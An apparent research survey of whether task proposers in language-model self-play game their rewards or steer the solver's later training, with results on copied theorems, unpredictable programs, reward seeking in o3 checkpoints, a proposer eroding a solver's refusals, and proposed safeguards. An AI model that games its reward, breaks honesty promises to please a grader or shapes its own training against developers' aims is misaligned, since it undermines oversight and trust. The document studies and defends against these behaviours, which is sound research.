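A difficulty reward works only when the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In another SGS run, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that scores each proof relative to the solver's other attempts at the same theorem. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly. More and more often, its eight attempts at a theorem all succeeded or all failed, and the proposer earned nothing in either case. The proposer stopped learning, and the fitted final solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO with no proposer.

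Bailey and colleagues usually train the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half its attempts. With this method, entropy declined slowly when the solver practised on the targets alone, but held steady when it also practised on the proposer's theorems. They suggest that the new theorems keep the solver's outputs varied, which makes the proposer's reward easier to earn.

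This is as close as the SGS experiments come to a proposer improving its own later rewards. There may be an incentive to steer, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, because theorems written now help later theorems keep earning reward. Nothing indicates that the proposer responded to it. Each update credited a theorem with its own round's reward, and new theorems would have had this side effect whatever led the proposer to write them. The effect also helped the solver.

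In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi found that the model's entropy fell during AZR self-play, and that it fell less in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer role wasn't trained. They suspect that updating one set of weights for two roles doubles the pressure on those weights. A proposer that optimized for later rewards would have an incentive to preserve the solver's variety, so the fall in entropy is evidence against steering in AZR, though weak evidence, because the shared weights make it hard to separate the effect of the proposer's tasks from the effect of its updates.

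Sundaram and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that self-play often ends in a sudden collapse of performance, but Chae and colleagues report a milder result, in which entropy collapsed but accuracy did not. Self-play improved results when a model had only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the untrained model did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

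### Difficulty and measured progress compared

SOAR compares the two kinds of reward most directly. Sundaram and colleagues trained some teachers on the student's measured progress and others on a difficulty reward. They then drew 128 questions from each trained teacher and gave them to fresh students, along with real hard problems. For three collections of competition mathematics, the table shows the percentage of held-out hard problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts.

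| Source of extra questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Difficulty-trained teachers | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Progress-trained teachers (MATH) | 19.1 | – | 9.0 |
| Progress-trained teachers (HARP) | – | 11.2 | 11.1 |

The progress-trained teachers did better on the collection they had trained for, and their results were more consistent. On MATH, the standard deviation across students was 3.7 points for the progress-trained teachers and 7.5 for the difficulty-trained ones. Students made little or no progress on any collection with questions from one of the three difficulty-trained teachers. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there were only three difficulty-trained teachers and four progress-trained teachers per collection. On OlympiadBench, which neither kind of teacher had trained for, the teachers trained on MATH progress had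 no advantage.

The difference in variety is clearer. Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of distinct concepts in sets of 128 questions. The untrained model scored 34.9, the progress-trained teachers 34.7 (HARP) and 32.0 (MATH), and the difficulty-trained teachers 10.8. During training, the difficulty-trained teachers' reward rose smoothly while the variety of their questions fell. Wrong answers can't account for the difficulty-trained teachers' weaker results, because 55.5% of their questions came with fully correct answers, compared with 36.5% for the progress-trained teachers.

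This is also gaming within a round. A dataset's difficulty reward was the average over its 64 questions, so 64 variations on one suitably hard question would earn as much as 64 different ones. R-Zero discourages this with a repetition penalty. The comparison in SOAR had no such penalty, and part of the collapse in variety is due to its absence.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers without promotion, so that every dataset was tested on the original student. Fresh students learned less from these teachers' questions than from those of teachers trained with promotion. Steering in SOAR could happen only through promotion, but promotion made the teachers better, presumably because they then had to find questions for a student that had already improved.

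The one run that Sundaram and colleagues plot shows no sign of the teacher keeping the reward low to avoid promotion. After the first promotion, the reward rose again between steps 80 and 86 and triggered a second.

### Renamed copies

*CompassPlay* tried to reward proposers for progress, but the result was the most blatant gaming in any of these experiments. In its Lean experiments, the proposer sees a seed theorem, whose proof serves as its reference. By round 75 under this reward, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, with a word overlap of more than 0.8 with their seed. Under a difficulty reward, the rate had dropped below 1% by round 40. In one early round, 77.5% of the proposer's theorems were identical to the seed after names and spacing were standardized, compared with 0.3% under the difficulty reward.

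A copy earns a high cosine immediately, so this too is gaming within a round.

Multiplying the reward by the novelty factor described earlier kept the copy rate below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. *CompassPlay* also tests each part of this reward separately. The table shows how many more targets were proved than in a run with the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115.

| Proposer's reward | Copies in round 115 | Extra targets proved |
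|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

After 150 rounds, the run with the combined reward had proved 2,031 targets and the run with the difficulty reward had proved 2,010. The combined reward reached 2,010 after 93 rounds. The differences between the rewards are small for a set of 3,323 targets, and each reward was tested in one run. They suggest that copying wastes training but does little harm, since even the run full of copies stayed slightly ahead of the difficulty reward.

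In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw the reference problems and the reward had no novelty factor. Over three runs each, the cosine reward scored higher than AZR's difficulty reward on both coding (58.4% against 56.9%) and mathematics (50.4% against 47.7%). The mathematics result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs. One further run trained only the solver and scored 48.0% on mathematics, so AZR's proposer reward may have added nothing there, although it did help on coding.

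### Does a reward for real progress prevent gaming?

Sundaram and colleagues argue that tying the teacher's reward to students' measured progress on real problems implicitly penalizes degenerate questions and reward hacking. Their evidence is decent, since students improved on test problems separate from the ones that determined the rewards.

The copying in *CompassPlay* looks like a counterexample. Its reward only estimates the solver's progress from gradients, but I don't think actually training the solver would expose the trick, because practice on a renamed theorem does help with the original.

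Suppose the solver proves the seed theorem in 3 of 8 attempts, and in 6 of 8 after training on a copy of it. A measured-progress reward would credit the proposer with the whole gain. The measurement would be accurate, but the solver had already proved this theorem, and getting better at it was not the goal.

So a progress reward doesn't reward tasks that fail to help with the reference problems, but it still rewards tasks that help only with those problems. How much this matters depends on how well the reference problems represent what the designers want, and on whether the proposer can see them. SOAR's teacher never sees the reference problems. Its prompt doesn't contain example questions either, partly because teachers in early experiments often copied them.

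Rewarding a proposer for the solver's measured progress doesn't guarantee that the solver improves either. *CompassPlay* tested a modified version of SOAR, and over 20 steps accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics. This was a single run that differed from the original method in five ways, and the decline may not have involved gaming.

### Collapse and the data gate

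Pu and colleagues argue that stability depends less on the choice of reward than on the gate, their term for the filter on what enters the training data. Their strict gate admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of Python programs, and repeated the experiments in a tiny artificial language whose programs always output exactly one whole number.

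They varied the rewards as well as the gate. The solver earned reward either for correct answers or for answers that matched its other attempts. The proposer earned 1 − s, with s computed either from the program's true output or from the output the proposer had claimed for it. The table shows final accuracy.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Output used for proposer's reward | Python | Artificial language |
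|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correctness | True | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correctness | True | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correctness | Claimed | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the gate, every Python run collapsed. When the solver was rewarded for correctness, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depends on details such as random ordering or how decimals are displayed. Nobody can predict such outputs reliably, so these programs earn the proposer a high reward under 1 − s, especially as Pu and colleagues' formula makes no exception for tasks the solver never gets right. The proposer was again gaming its reward within a round. The artificial language has no such programs,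 and its runs with a correctness reward stayed near their starting accuracy.

When rewarded for agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was close to 100% and its accuracy close to zero. This happened faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to this proposer's clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily converge on the same answer.

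Of these results, this one looks the most like steering, but the proposer's training credited only the current reward, and Pu and colleagues' explanation doesn't require foresight. It resembles steering because the proposer's tasks speed up the solver's collapse, and once the solver is always wrong, 1 − s is close to its maximum for any task, which is the outcome a far-sighted proposer would aim for.

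Pu and colleagues claim that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, which is compatible with the SGS results. In SGS, Lean checks every proof, which rules out ambiguous answers much as the gate does. The SGS run without a Guide didn't collapse, but its proposer still padded its theorems. Pu and colleagues also tested only difficulty rewards for the proposer, so their experiments don't show how a reward for measured progress would behave without a gate.

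### What steering would look like in the logs

No published experiment seems to test a language-model proposer for steering across rounds. A brief search of papers since mid-2025 found none, but it was too limited to rule one out. The closest thing is an argument in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, which describes several "dominant" strategies for a very capable proposer under which the solver learns nothing useful. One of them, a "tunnel-vision" strategy, would also work in Absolute Zero. If these strategies are dominant in the usual sense, they give the proposer its highest reward whatever the solver does, so it would not need to plan for later rounds to adopt them.

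Under a difficulty reward, a steering proposer would choose tasks that pay no more now than the alternatives but slow the solver's learning on the families that currently earn reward. Several signs would point to this:

- Among families that pay equally well now, the proposer increasingly picks those on which the solver learns most slowly.
- The solver improves less on the rewarded families than it would after training on other tasks with the same solve rate.
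- The proposer accepts a lower reward now and earns more later. This would be the most telling sign, because one-round training works against it.
- If the proposer can tell how far the run has gone, the pattern fades towards the end, when there are few later rewards left to protect.

The usual curves of average reward and solver accuracy can't show most of this, and they are easy to misread. When Wingard and two teammates replicated AZR on a small scale in about five days, the proposer's reward jumped around step 180, just as the solver's accuracy dropped. The reward had only risen from negative values to zero, because the model had learned to format its proposals correctly. Wingard suspects that learning this format interfered with the solver's answers. From the curves alone, the proposer could seem to be benefiting from a weaker solver.

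A proposer that can no longer produce useful proposals can look like one that is deliberately withholding them. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training data late in training, and the solver stopped improving. In a variant of SOAR whose teachers wrote the question and the answer in separate steps, the teacher's reward soon levelled off and no run had more than one promotion. A teacher avoiding promotion would produce much the same results, but these teachers' questions were also less useful to fresh students, which suggests they were simply worse at teaching.

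Chae and colleagues gave questions from different stages of an AZR run to the same two models, so that changes in the solver couldn't affect the comparison. The later questions were harder, but this isn't a sign of steering either. Because the solver keeps improving, a difficulty reward favors harder questions in every round.

The damage from training data can evidently also be delayed by hundreds of steps, even when no one planned it. Pu and colleagues trained one model with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let through 5% of the programs that failed the check. The run kept pace with one that stayed strict until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run.

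An experiment could separate these explanations by intervening in the training. In one possible design, which doesn't come from a paper, the experimenter copies the solver partway through a run, then trains one copy on the proposer's latest tasks and the other on tasks from different families with the same solve rates. The same frozen proposer then writes new tasks for both copies. If it earns an average of 0.60 per task from the first copy and 0.45 from the second, its earlier choice of tasks raised its later reward by 0.15 per task.

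That would establish an effect on later rewards, but the proposer might have produced it by accident. The second step is to train two proposers from the same starting point against one solver, which trains only on the first proposer's tasks. Both proposers then have the same solver and the same current rewards, but only the first can influence later rewards. If training credits each task only with the current round's reward, the two should develop nearly the same preferences. If the first proposer repeatedly learned to favour tasks that slow the solver's learning and the second did not, later rewards would have to be affecting the first one's training in some way.

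## How a proposer rewarded one round at a time could still act for later rounds

Suppose that, in the two-proposer experiment, the proposer that could influence its later rewards learned to slow the solver down. If each update credited a task only with the current round's reward, later rewards must have influenced the proposer's behavior in some other way. Developers might have chosen among proposers by their results over a whole run. The proposer's prompt might have carried information from one round to the next. Training might have given the proposer a goal that extends beyond the current round, or made it pursue reward itself. These explanations differ greatly in what they require of the proposer.

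| Route | Needs foresight? | Needs knowledge of the training setup? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection over whole runs | No | No | Proposers that already differ, and a ranking that depends on later rounds |
| Memory in the prompt | Only for deliberate use | Some, but a log can supply it | Text that survives from round to round |
| A goal that outlasts the round | Yes | Enough to know that the solver keeps changing | Little or no cost in current reward |
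| Pursuit of reward | Yes, to act for later rounds | Yes | Concern for reward beyond the current round |

### Selection over whole runs

Almost every training project has an outer loop in which developers try several prompts and learning rates, save checkpoints, and build on whatever did best. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a loop of this kind made tiny learners cooperate with their later selves even though their own updates were myopic. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a training loop runs many instances of one model, carries the rewarded ones into the next round and drops the rest. This selection works even if no instance looks ahead.

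Whether selection favours steering depends on how developers choose between proposers. In the earlier example with two families of programs, a proposer that wrote only untraceable programs earned more under AZR's formula than one that wrote only learnable loops. Developers who selected for reward would therefore keep the proposer that taught nothing, while those who tested the solvers would keep the one that wrote learnable loops. Researchers usually judge self-play systems by the solver's accuracy, so their choices should mostly favour proposers whose early tasks help the solver later. A population method that ranked proposers by their own rewards would be more worrying.

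Selection among runs is also weak, because picking the best of 16 runs supplies at most four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4). That is enough to choose among existing proposers, but hardly enough to build a plan. By comparison, ordinary updates use scores from thousands of tasks in a single run.

Those updates are a kind of selection too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes them with the Price equation from evolutionary theory, in which a trait's average changes according to how strongly the trait covaries with success. Its simplest experiment trains a policy over a fixed list of actions with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares samples drawn for the same prompt. Reward depended on an action's quality and not on a second trait that was correlated with quality. The second trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.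 A habit of steering could likewise spread without being rewarded for its later effects, if it tended to accompany tasks that receive high reward now.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast this happens. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the samples, and Ā is its average advantage (its score relative to the other samples), then each batch changes the behaviour's log-weight by

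κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. With that constant fitted on one run, a companion equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Suppose a fifth of a proposer's tasks come from a preference for families that the solver learns slowly. If those tasks now have an average advantage of 0.1, the preference grows by 0.02κη per batch, and if the advantage is −0.1, it shrinks at the same rate. Selection doesn't change the preference if the advantage is zero, and can't strengthen it if no task ever shows it. The formula doesn't include the rewards of later rounds, so within a run this kind of selection can favour steering only by coincidence.

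### Memory in the prompt

AZR keeps valid problems in a task buffer and shows the proposer a few of them before it writes a new one. The proposer's choices in one round therefore reach later rounds as text in its prompt, separately from their effect on the proposer's or solver's parameters.

Imitation alone can make this matter. Suppose each prompt contains one earlier program, and the proposer writes a tangled program 80% of the time after seeing a tangled one and 30% of the time otherwise. Even if both kinds earn the same reward, the share x of tangled programs settles where

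x = 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x)

which gives 60%, twice the rate of a proposer that never saw a tangled example. The numbers are invented, and AZR's instruction to write something different should work against imitation. But they show how a buffer can amplify a tendency over many rounds without any planning.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI teacher with a much better memory. Rather than writing the tasks, this teacher adds advice to the student's prompts during training, either a strategy for a whole class of tasks or a hint for one hard task. The researchers evaluate the student without this advice. After every ten training steps, the teacher can make up to 15 queries about the student's recent work. It can look up success rates, read individual attempts, compare all the attempts at one task, and reread its own last three decisions to judge whether they helped. It then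 revises its advice for the next ten steps.

In one run on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the teacher began its update at step 40 by checking the success rates and found that three of the six kinds of task were lagging. It read four failed attempts from each, then checked its last three decisions. Before the teacher decides whether to use a new strategy, the system tests the current student on held-out tasks with the new strategy, the old one and none, and shows the teacher the three scores.

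The teacher in *AutoScaffold* is GPT-5.5, which is frozen and earns no reward. It acts to influence the student's later parameters because its instructions describe that job. *AutoScaffold* is therefore evidence that a current model can guide another model's training over many updates, but not that training would give a proposer that goal.

With the guidance, students reached 93.9% success on ALFWorld, 7.2 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the queries and the memory with a fixed sample of failures, success fell by 8.6 points, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the queries. Removing the trial of new strategies lowered success more, to 79.8%, which is below ordinary training. Even a strong model with a detailed log seems to predict poorly what will help a student unless it can test its guesses.

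Suppose developers trained such a teacher and rewarded it after each block of ten steps for the student's gain over that block. Each update would still credit only one block, so the log wouldn't create an incentive to plan for later blocks, but it would make such a plan easier to carry out. SOAR's teacher can't see how close it is to triggering a promotion, but a teacher with a log could. A proposer could also learn from a log without any training update. If past entries showed that loops earned 0.5 and then 0.1, while tangled programs kept earning 0.5, a capable model could work out which family to protect. It would act on this only if it was trying to raise its total reward.

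### Goals that don't end with the round

Hubinger distinguishes two ways in which training can produce a non-myopic model. Developers may choose an objective that rewards performance across episodes, for example by using population-based training, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or they may reward only the current episode, but the model learns a different, non-myopic goal, which is a failure of inner alignment. He finds the second quite plausible because non-myopic agents might be simpler or easier for training to find.

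One reply is that gradient descent should correct the problem. If some parameters control how far ahead the model looks, each update should reduce that distance until the model is fully myopic. Hubinger answers that training sets a discount factor between the steps of an episode but none between episodes. An agent that has learned to consider later steps, and whose actions carry over into the next episode, may therefore keep considering steps beyond the current episode. This argument applies somewhat to a tutor like Sherpa's, which learns to send messages whose benefits come several turns later. It applies less to AZR's proposer, which writes one text, gets one reward and has no later steps to consider.

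Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals that outlast the episode. One is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has learned to want a mathematics problem solved may still want this after its five minutes are up. Another is that a model may not think in calendar time while its goals are forming. It may count tokens or simulated steps instead, and a goal can't easily stop at a boundary that the model has no reason to track. For example, a round of self-play ends with an update to the solver that the proposer never observes. A model might also start with a mix of short-term habits and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants, although Carlsmith is wary of reading much into the parallel with humans.

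His main argument against models developing such goals is that training applies no direct pressure towards them and penalizes them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. If the model spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem next century, it scores badly. Developers can also deliberately give the model chances to sacrifice reward within the episode for later results, and train it not to take them. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because afterwards a model with a long-term goal may pass up these chances to avoid being changed.

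This argument works against steering that lowers the proposer's reward in the current round, but steering can also leave that reward unchanged. In the first round of the two-family example, both families earn the same reward, so a proposer that preferred tangled programs for the sake of later rounds would lose nothing, and the update would not change its preference. Training corrects the proposer only when loops earn more reward.

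Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent could actively lengthen a model's horizon, because a far-sighted model would play along with training and so score better. But a gradient reflects only tiny changes to the parameters, each of which has to raise the reward, and making a model care slightly further ahead may not raise it. He compares this to turning someone who wants to spend time with his family into a longtermist by adjusting a few synapses. He doesn't rule it out, since gradient descent often finds unexpected paths through high-dimensional spaces.

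A proposer could have a long-term goal other than collecting reward. Carlsmith discusses developers who want a model to care about next year's profits but can't wait a year to reward it, so they reward actions that look likely to be profitable. Difficulty rewards and gradient-alignment rewards work the same way, rewarding the proposer now based on a forecast of the solver's progress. If this taught a proposer to care about the solver's long-run skill, it would be looking far ahead, but not for the sake of its own later reward. Carlsmith worries, though, that judging actions by their expected effects makes it hard to tell which long-term goal the model is learning. In AZR, a proposer that wants the solver to learn and one that wants it to keep failing could earn the same reward for two tasks with the same solve rate.

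He thinks longer episodes also make lasting goals somewhat more likely, mainly because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant effects. By that argument, SOAR's reward for measured progress is a little riskier than AZR's reward, although ten student updates is still a short span.

### Habits or plans

Some researchers object that all of this assumes too much about what training produces. A policy gradient makes actions more likely if they scored well in the past. The result may be a large collection of previously rewarded habits, with no process that works out which action would bring the most reward. The objection also applies to outer loops. If developers keep the proposers with the highest totals over 50 rounds, they get proposers that repeat whatever behavior went with high totals, and these proposers may not be planning anything.

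Defenders of the planning view reply that habits adapt slowly, because they change only after the model has tried something and been scored for it. A model that can predict consequences can find a better action before taking it, so training should favour planning wherever it helps. This holds only if the predictions are accurate enough and planning takes little compute, which is doubtful for a proposer. A proposer would have to predict how one task among thousands will change a solver with billions of parameters, and AutoScaffold's teacher did badly at a similar job when it couldn't test its guesses.

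The objection makes it less likely that the proposer plans for later rounds, but a habit of writing tangled programs wastes the solver's training however it arose. Only a proposer that plans would stop holding back useful tasks near the end of a run, so its behavior then would distinguish planning from habit.

Language models can already plan before self-play begins, so the more pressing question is whether reinforcement learning trains them to use that ability to get reward.

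### Reward seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model seeking the grader's approval usually behaves the same way as one seeking the developers' approval.

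The researchers separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI models respond, so they give the model no behavior to imitate. If both copies write in the style they believe graders prefer, the model is siding with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party each time on short Python tasks.

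They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as the run went on. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other, with no grader involved, the results changed little.

In one test, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

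| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate considerably, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than either number alone, and it grew from 16 points to 78. Similarly, teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

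The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a replication attempt, made during a training course, that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward seeking.

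Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make traits like this more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures as measurable quantities, and the researchers verified it on several reinforcement learning setups. *Physics of RL* proposes training diversity as one such pressure. In its toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds the condition that what the model learns in one environment has to carry over to the others.

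This suggests that in self-play, reward seeking is more likely to come from the solver's role than the proposer's. The solver faces a stream of new problems, so it could benefit from a general ability to work out what the checker rewards. The proposer does one job under one formula, so a few fixed habits may get it just as much reward. But if both roles share weights, a tendency the model picks up while solving could reappear when it writes tasks.

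Keeping the trait to graded settings wouldn't help much either, because a proposer in self-play is always doing graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than usual elsewhere, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and it could see a grader.

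### Which reward, and over what period?

Reward seeking doesn't imply planning for later rounds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a Redwood Research essay, treats a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the model believes will lead to some result. A model can have such a motivation without any coherent long-term goal. A proposer that seeks the current round's reward would game that reward skilfully and ignore later rounds.

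If one model plays both roles, it's also unclear which reward it would seek. The following calculation is original and uses AZR's rules, under which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formatted one earns −0.5, and the proposer earns 1 − s. Suppose the model tries to maximize the sum of all the rewards that a task produces over eight attempts:

- With 2 correct attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 and the solver −1, for a total of −0.25.
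- With 4 correct attempts, the total is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.
- With 8 correct attempts, the proposer earns nothing and the solver earns 8.

Such a model would write problems that it can always solve, the opposite of what a difficulty reward is meant to encourage. It would have no incentive to fail at its own tasks, because a deliberate mistake would lower its solver reward by 1.5 and raise its proposer reward by at most 0.125. AZR's training would discourage writing such easy problems, since it credits a proposal only with the proposer's reward. The training would favour a narrower kind of reward seeker, one that pursues whatever reward the current output receives.

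That same pressure should discourage concern for later rounds whenever it lowers the current round's reward, but again it would have no effect when the options earn equal reward. So a reward-seeking proposer is most likely to steer later rounds if it knows how the loop works, cares about reward in general, and can choose among many tasks that earn about the same reward.

Apollo Research, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasons without prompting that its present actions could become training data and influence its future self. Apollo Research detected this in one or two of every thousand runs, in tests that never mentioned training. A proposer that reasoned this way about its solver would know enough to steer it deliberately, and if the two shared weights, the solver would be the proposer's own future self. The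 proposer would not necessarily use that knowledge to gain reward, though. In the examples, GLM-5.3 was reasoning about what kind of agent to become.

Højmark and colleagues' method could be used to test proposers, although nobody appears to have tried. One copy of a proposer would learn from documents saying that training rewards each task for its effect on all later rounds. Another copy would learn from documents saying that only the current round counts. If only the first copy then avoided teaching the solver skills that would make later tasks easy, the proposer would be acting on its beliefs about later reward. If both copies wrote similar tasks, reward seeking would be unlikely to lead to steering in that model.

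### A proposer that changes the solver's values

The routes so far involve the solver's abilities, but one participant in an online discussion of the *Absolute Zero* paper by Zhao and colleagues worried about its willingness to do certain tasks. Most programming tasks are ethically neutral, but a proposer might discover that some are hard because the solver finds their content or framing distasteful. The solver would then learn to overcome its qualms. The participant feared that this could lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

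A proposer would not need foresight to act for later rounds. Suppose the solver refuses a task in six of eight attempts and solves it in the other two. Under AZR's formula the proposer gets a reward of 0.75, and the solver's update reinforces the two attempts that complied. Once the solver complies every time, the proposer gets no reward for the task, so training shifts it toward tasks the solver still refuses. Each step is rewarded in its own round, but over many rounds the proposer would train away the solver's refusals one after another. AZR leaves little room for this because its tasks are short programs whose output the solver has to work out, and they contain little to object to. The risk would be greater in a system that gave its solver open-ended tasks.

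Another participant thought it very problematic to give an AI so much control over its own training. The reply was that the main problem is learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, rather than the AI's control, and that this makes models less well behaved by default in all current reinforcement learning, including self-play. If that is right, a solver trained on human-written problems should end up just as badly behaved as one trained on the same number of the proposer's problems, whereas it should behave better if the proposer's choices matter. Nobody in the discussion had data on this.

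Zhao and colleagues also reported a warning sign, an "uh-oh moment" in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote, while reasoning, about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. The passage is unpleasant, but it is a single example and doesn't show a proposer choosing tasks to change its solver.

A toy experiment shows how far a model's character can drift when it influences its own training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions mostly about itself, using the model's own scores for its answers, from 0 to 9, as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model, and all ended up somewhat different. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one kind spoke as a party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as complete and well structured. The model wasn't directly rewarded for choosing high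 scores, so the drift didn't require it to plan for them. AZR's solver has much less freedom, because the Python interpreter checks its answers.

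## Ways to draw the episode boundary and what they cost

A proposer can earn reward for what the solver learns from its tasks without getting credit for later rewards that this learning makes possible. In the earlier notation, the reward r_t may depend on the updated solver θ_{t+1}, but the score that reinforces the tasks x_t must not include r_{t+1} or any later reward.

Designers can enforce the episode boundary in two ways. They can leave later rewards out of the proposer's score, which hides the incentive to influence them, in Krueger and colleagues' sense. Or they can prevent tasks from changing later rewards, which removes the incentive. Hiding the incentive is fragile, because an outer loop or a proposer that reasons about its rewards can reveal it again. Removing it is safer but harder, because a solver that learns from the proposer's tasks will nearly always change the rewards for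 later tasks.

### Comparing tasks against the same solver

If earlier rounds affect all of a round's tasks equally, a leave-one-out baseline within that round cancels the effect. In SOAR, the baseline also cancels the effect of drawing easy reference problems, because Sundaram and colleagues test all the datasets in a step on the same problems.

This matters most when training pools tasks from different rounds. Suppose developers fine-tune a proposer on the highest-reward half of all its past tasks. Under a difficulty reward, tasks might average 0.6 in rounds that follow a stretch of unteachable programs and 0.3 in rounds that follow teachable ones. Most of the selected tasks would then come from the higher-reward rounds, when the proposer was probably still writing unteachable programs. Fine-tuning on them would reinforce writing such programs, which kept the solver weak. Selecting the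 highest-reward half of each round instead avoids this and has almost no downside.

The comparison doesn't cancel effects that differ between tasks. Once the solver has learned one family of programs, the other family earns more reward in every round, so training still drifts towards it. A baseline used in the updates also doesn't affect developers' later choice among proposers if they choose by total reward.

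### Freezing the solver while the proposer trains

In R-Zero, the solver's parameters stay fixed for the five steps in which the challenger (the proposer) trains, so a question from the first step can't change the reward for a question in the fifth. Even if the training code credited each question with the reward from all five steps, the challenger would gain nothing by choosing early questions to influence later rewards within that phase.

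Two systems from 2026, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* and *Beyond Uncertainty*, also alternate the two roles' training in this way. *Beyond Uncertainty* scores each question against several variants of the solver and adds a bonus when their answers disagree. A far-sighted challenger would have an incentive to keep those variants different from one another, but it can't affect them during its own phase.

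Freezing the solver removes the incentive only within each phase. Between phases, the solver trains on the challenger's questions, and the challenger's next phase begins with the updated solver. Crediting or selecting challengers on their reward over several phases would therefore bring the incentive back. Freezing also prevents the system from rewarding the challenger for the solver's measured progress, unless it trains a separate copy of the solver to measure that progress.

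The freezes also do not make self-play stable. Huang and colleagues found that mathematics accuracy eventually fell at every model size they tried. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one iteration, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three.

### Trial updates that leave no trace

Rollback fits the aim most directly because the reward depends on one trial update, and the next round starts from the solver as it was before that update.

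But a solver whose updates are always rolled back never learns, so some updates have to persist. In SOAR, a promotion makes an update permanent, and the threshold for promotion gives a far-sighted teacher a reason to keep the student's gains small. Promoting students on a random schedule would remove the threshold, but gains would still get harder after each promotion, so a teacher that maximizes its total reward across promotions could get more by keeping the student weak. Dropping promotion altogether removes this incentive, but Sundaram and colleagues' teachers were less useful without promotion.

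Scoring by gradients, as in *CompassPlay*, also leaves the solver unchanged, but the solver trains on the proposer's tasks afterwards, so those tasks still affect later rewards. The protection against steering comes from crediting each task only with its own round's score.

### Rotating proposers among solvers

Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tested on small learners, would give each of several proposers a different solver every round. If a proposer gave up reward to prepare a solver, only the next proposer to receive that solver would benefit. If developers select proposers by comparing their rewards, the sacrifice would also make the first proposer less likely to be selected, because it lowers that proposer's reward and raises a competitor's.

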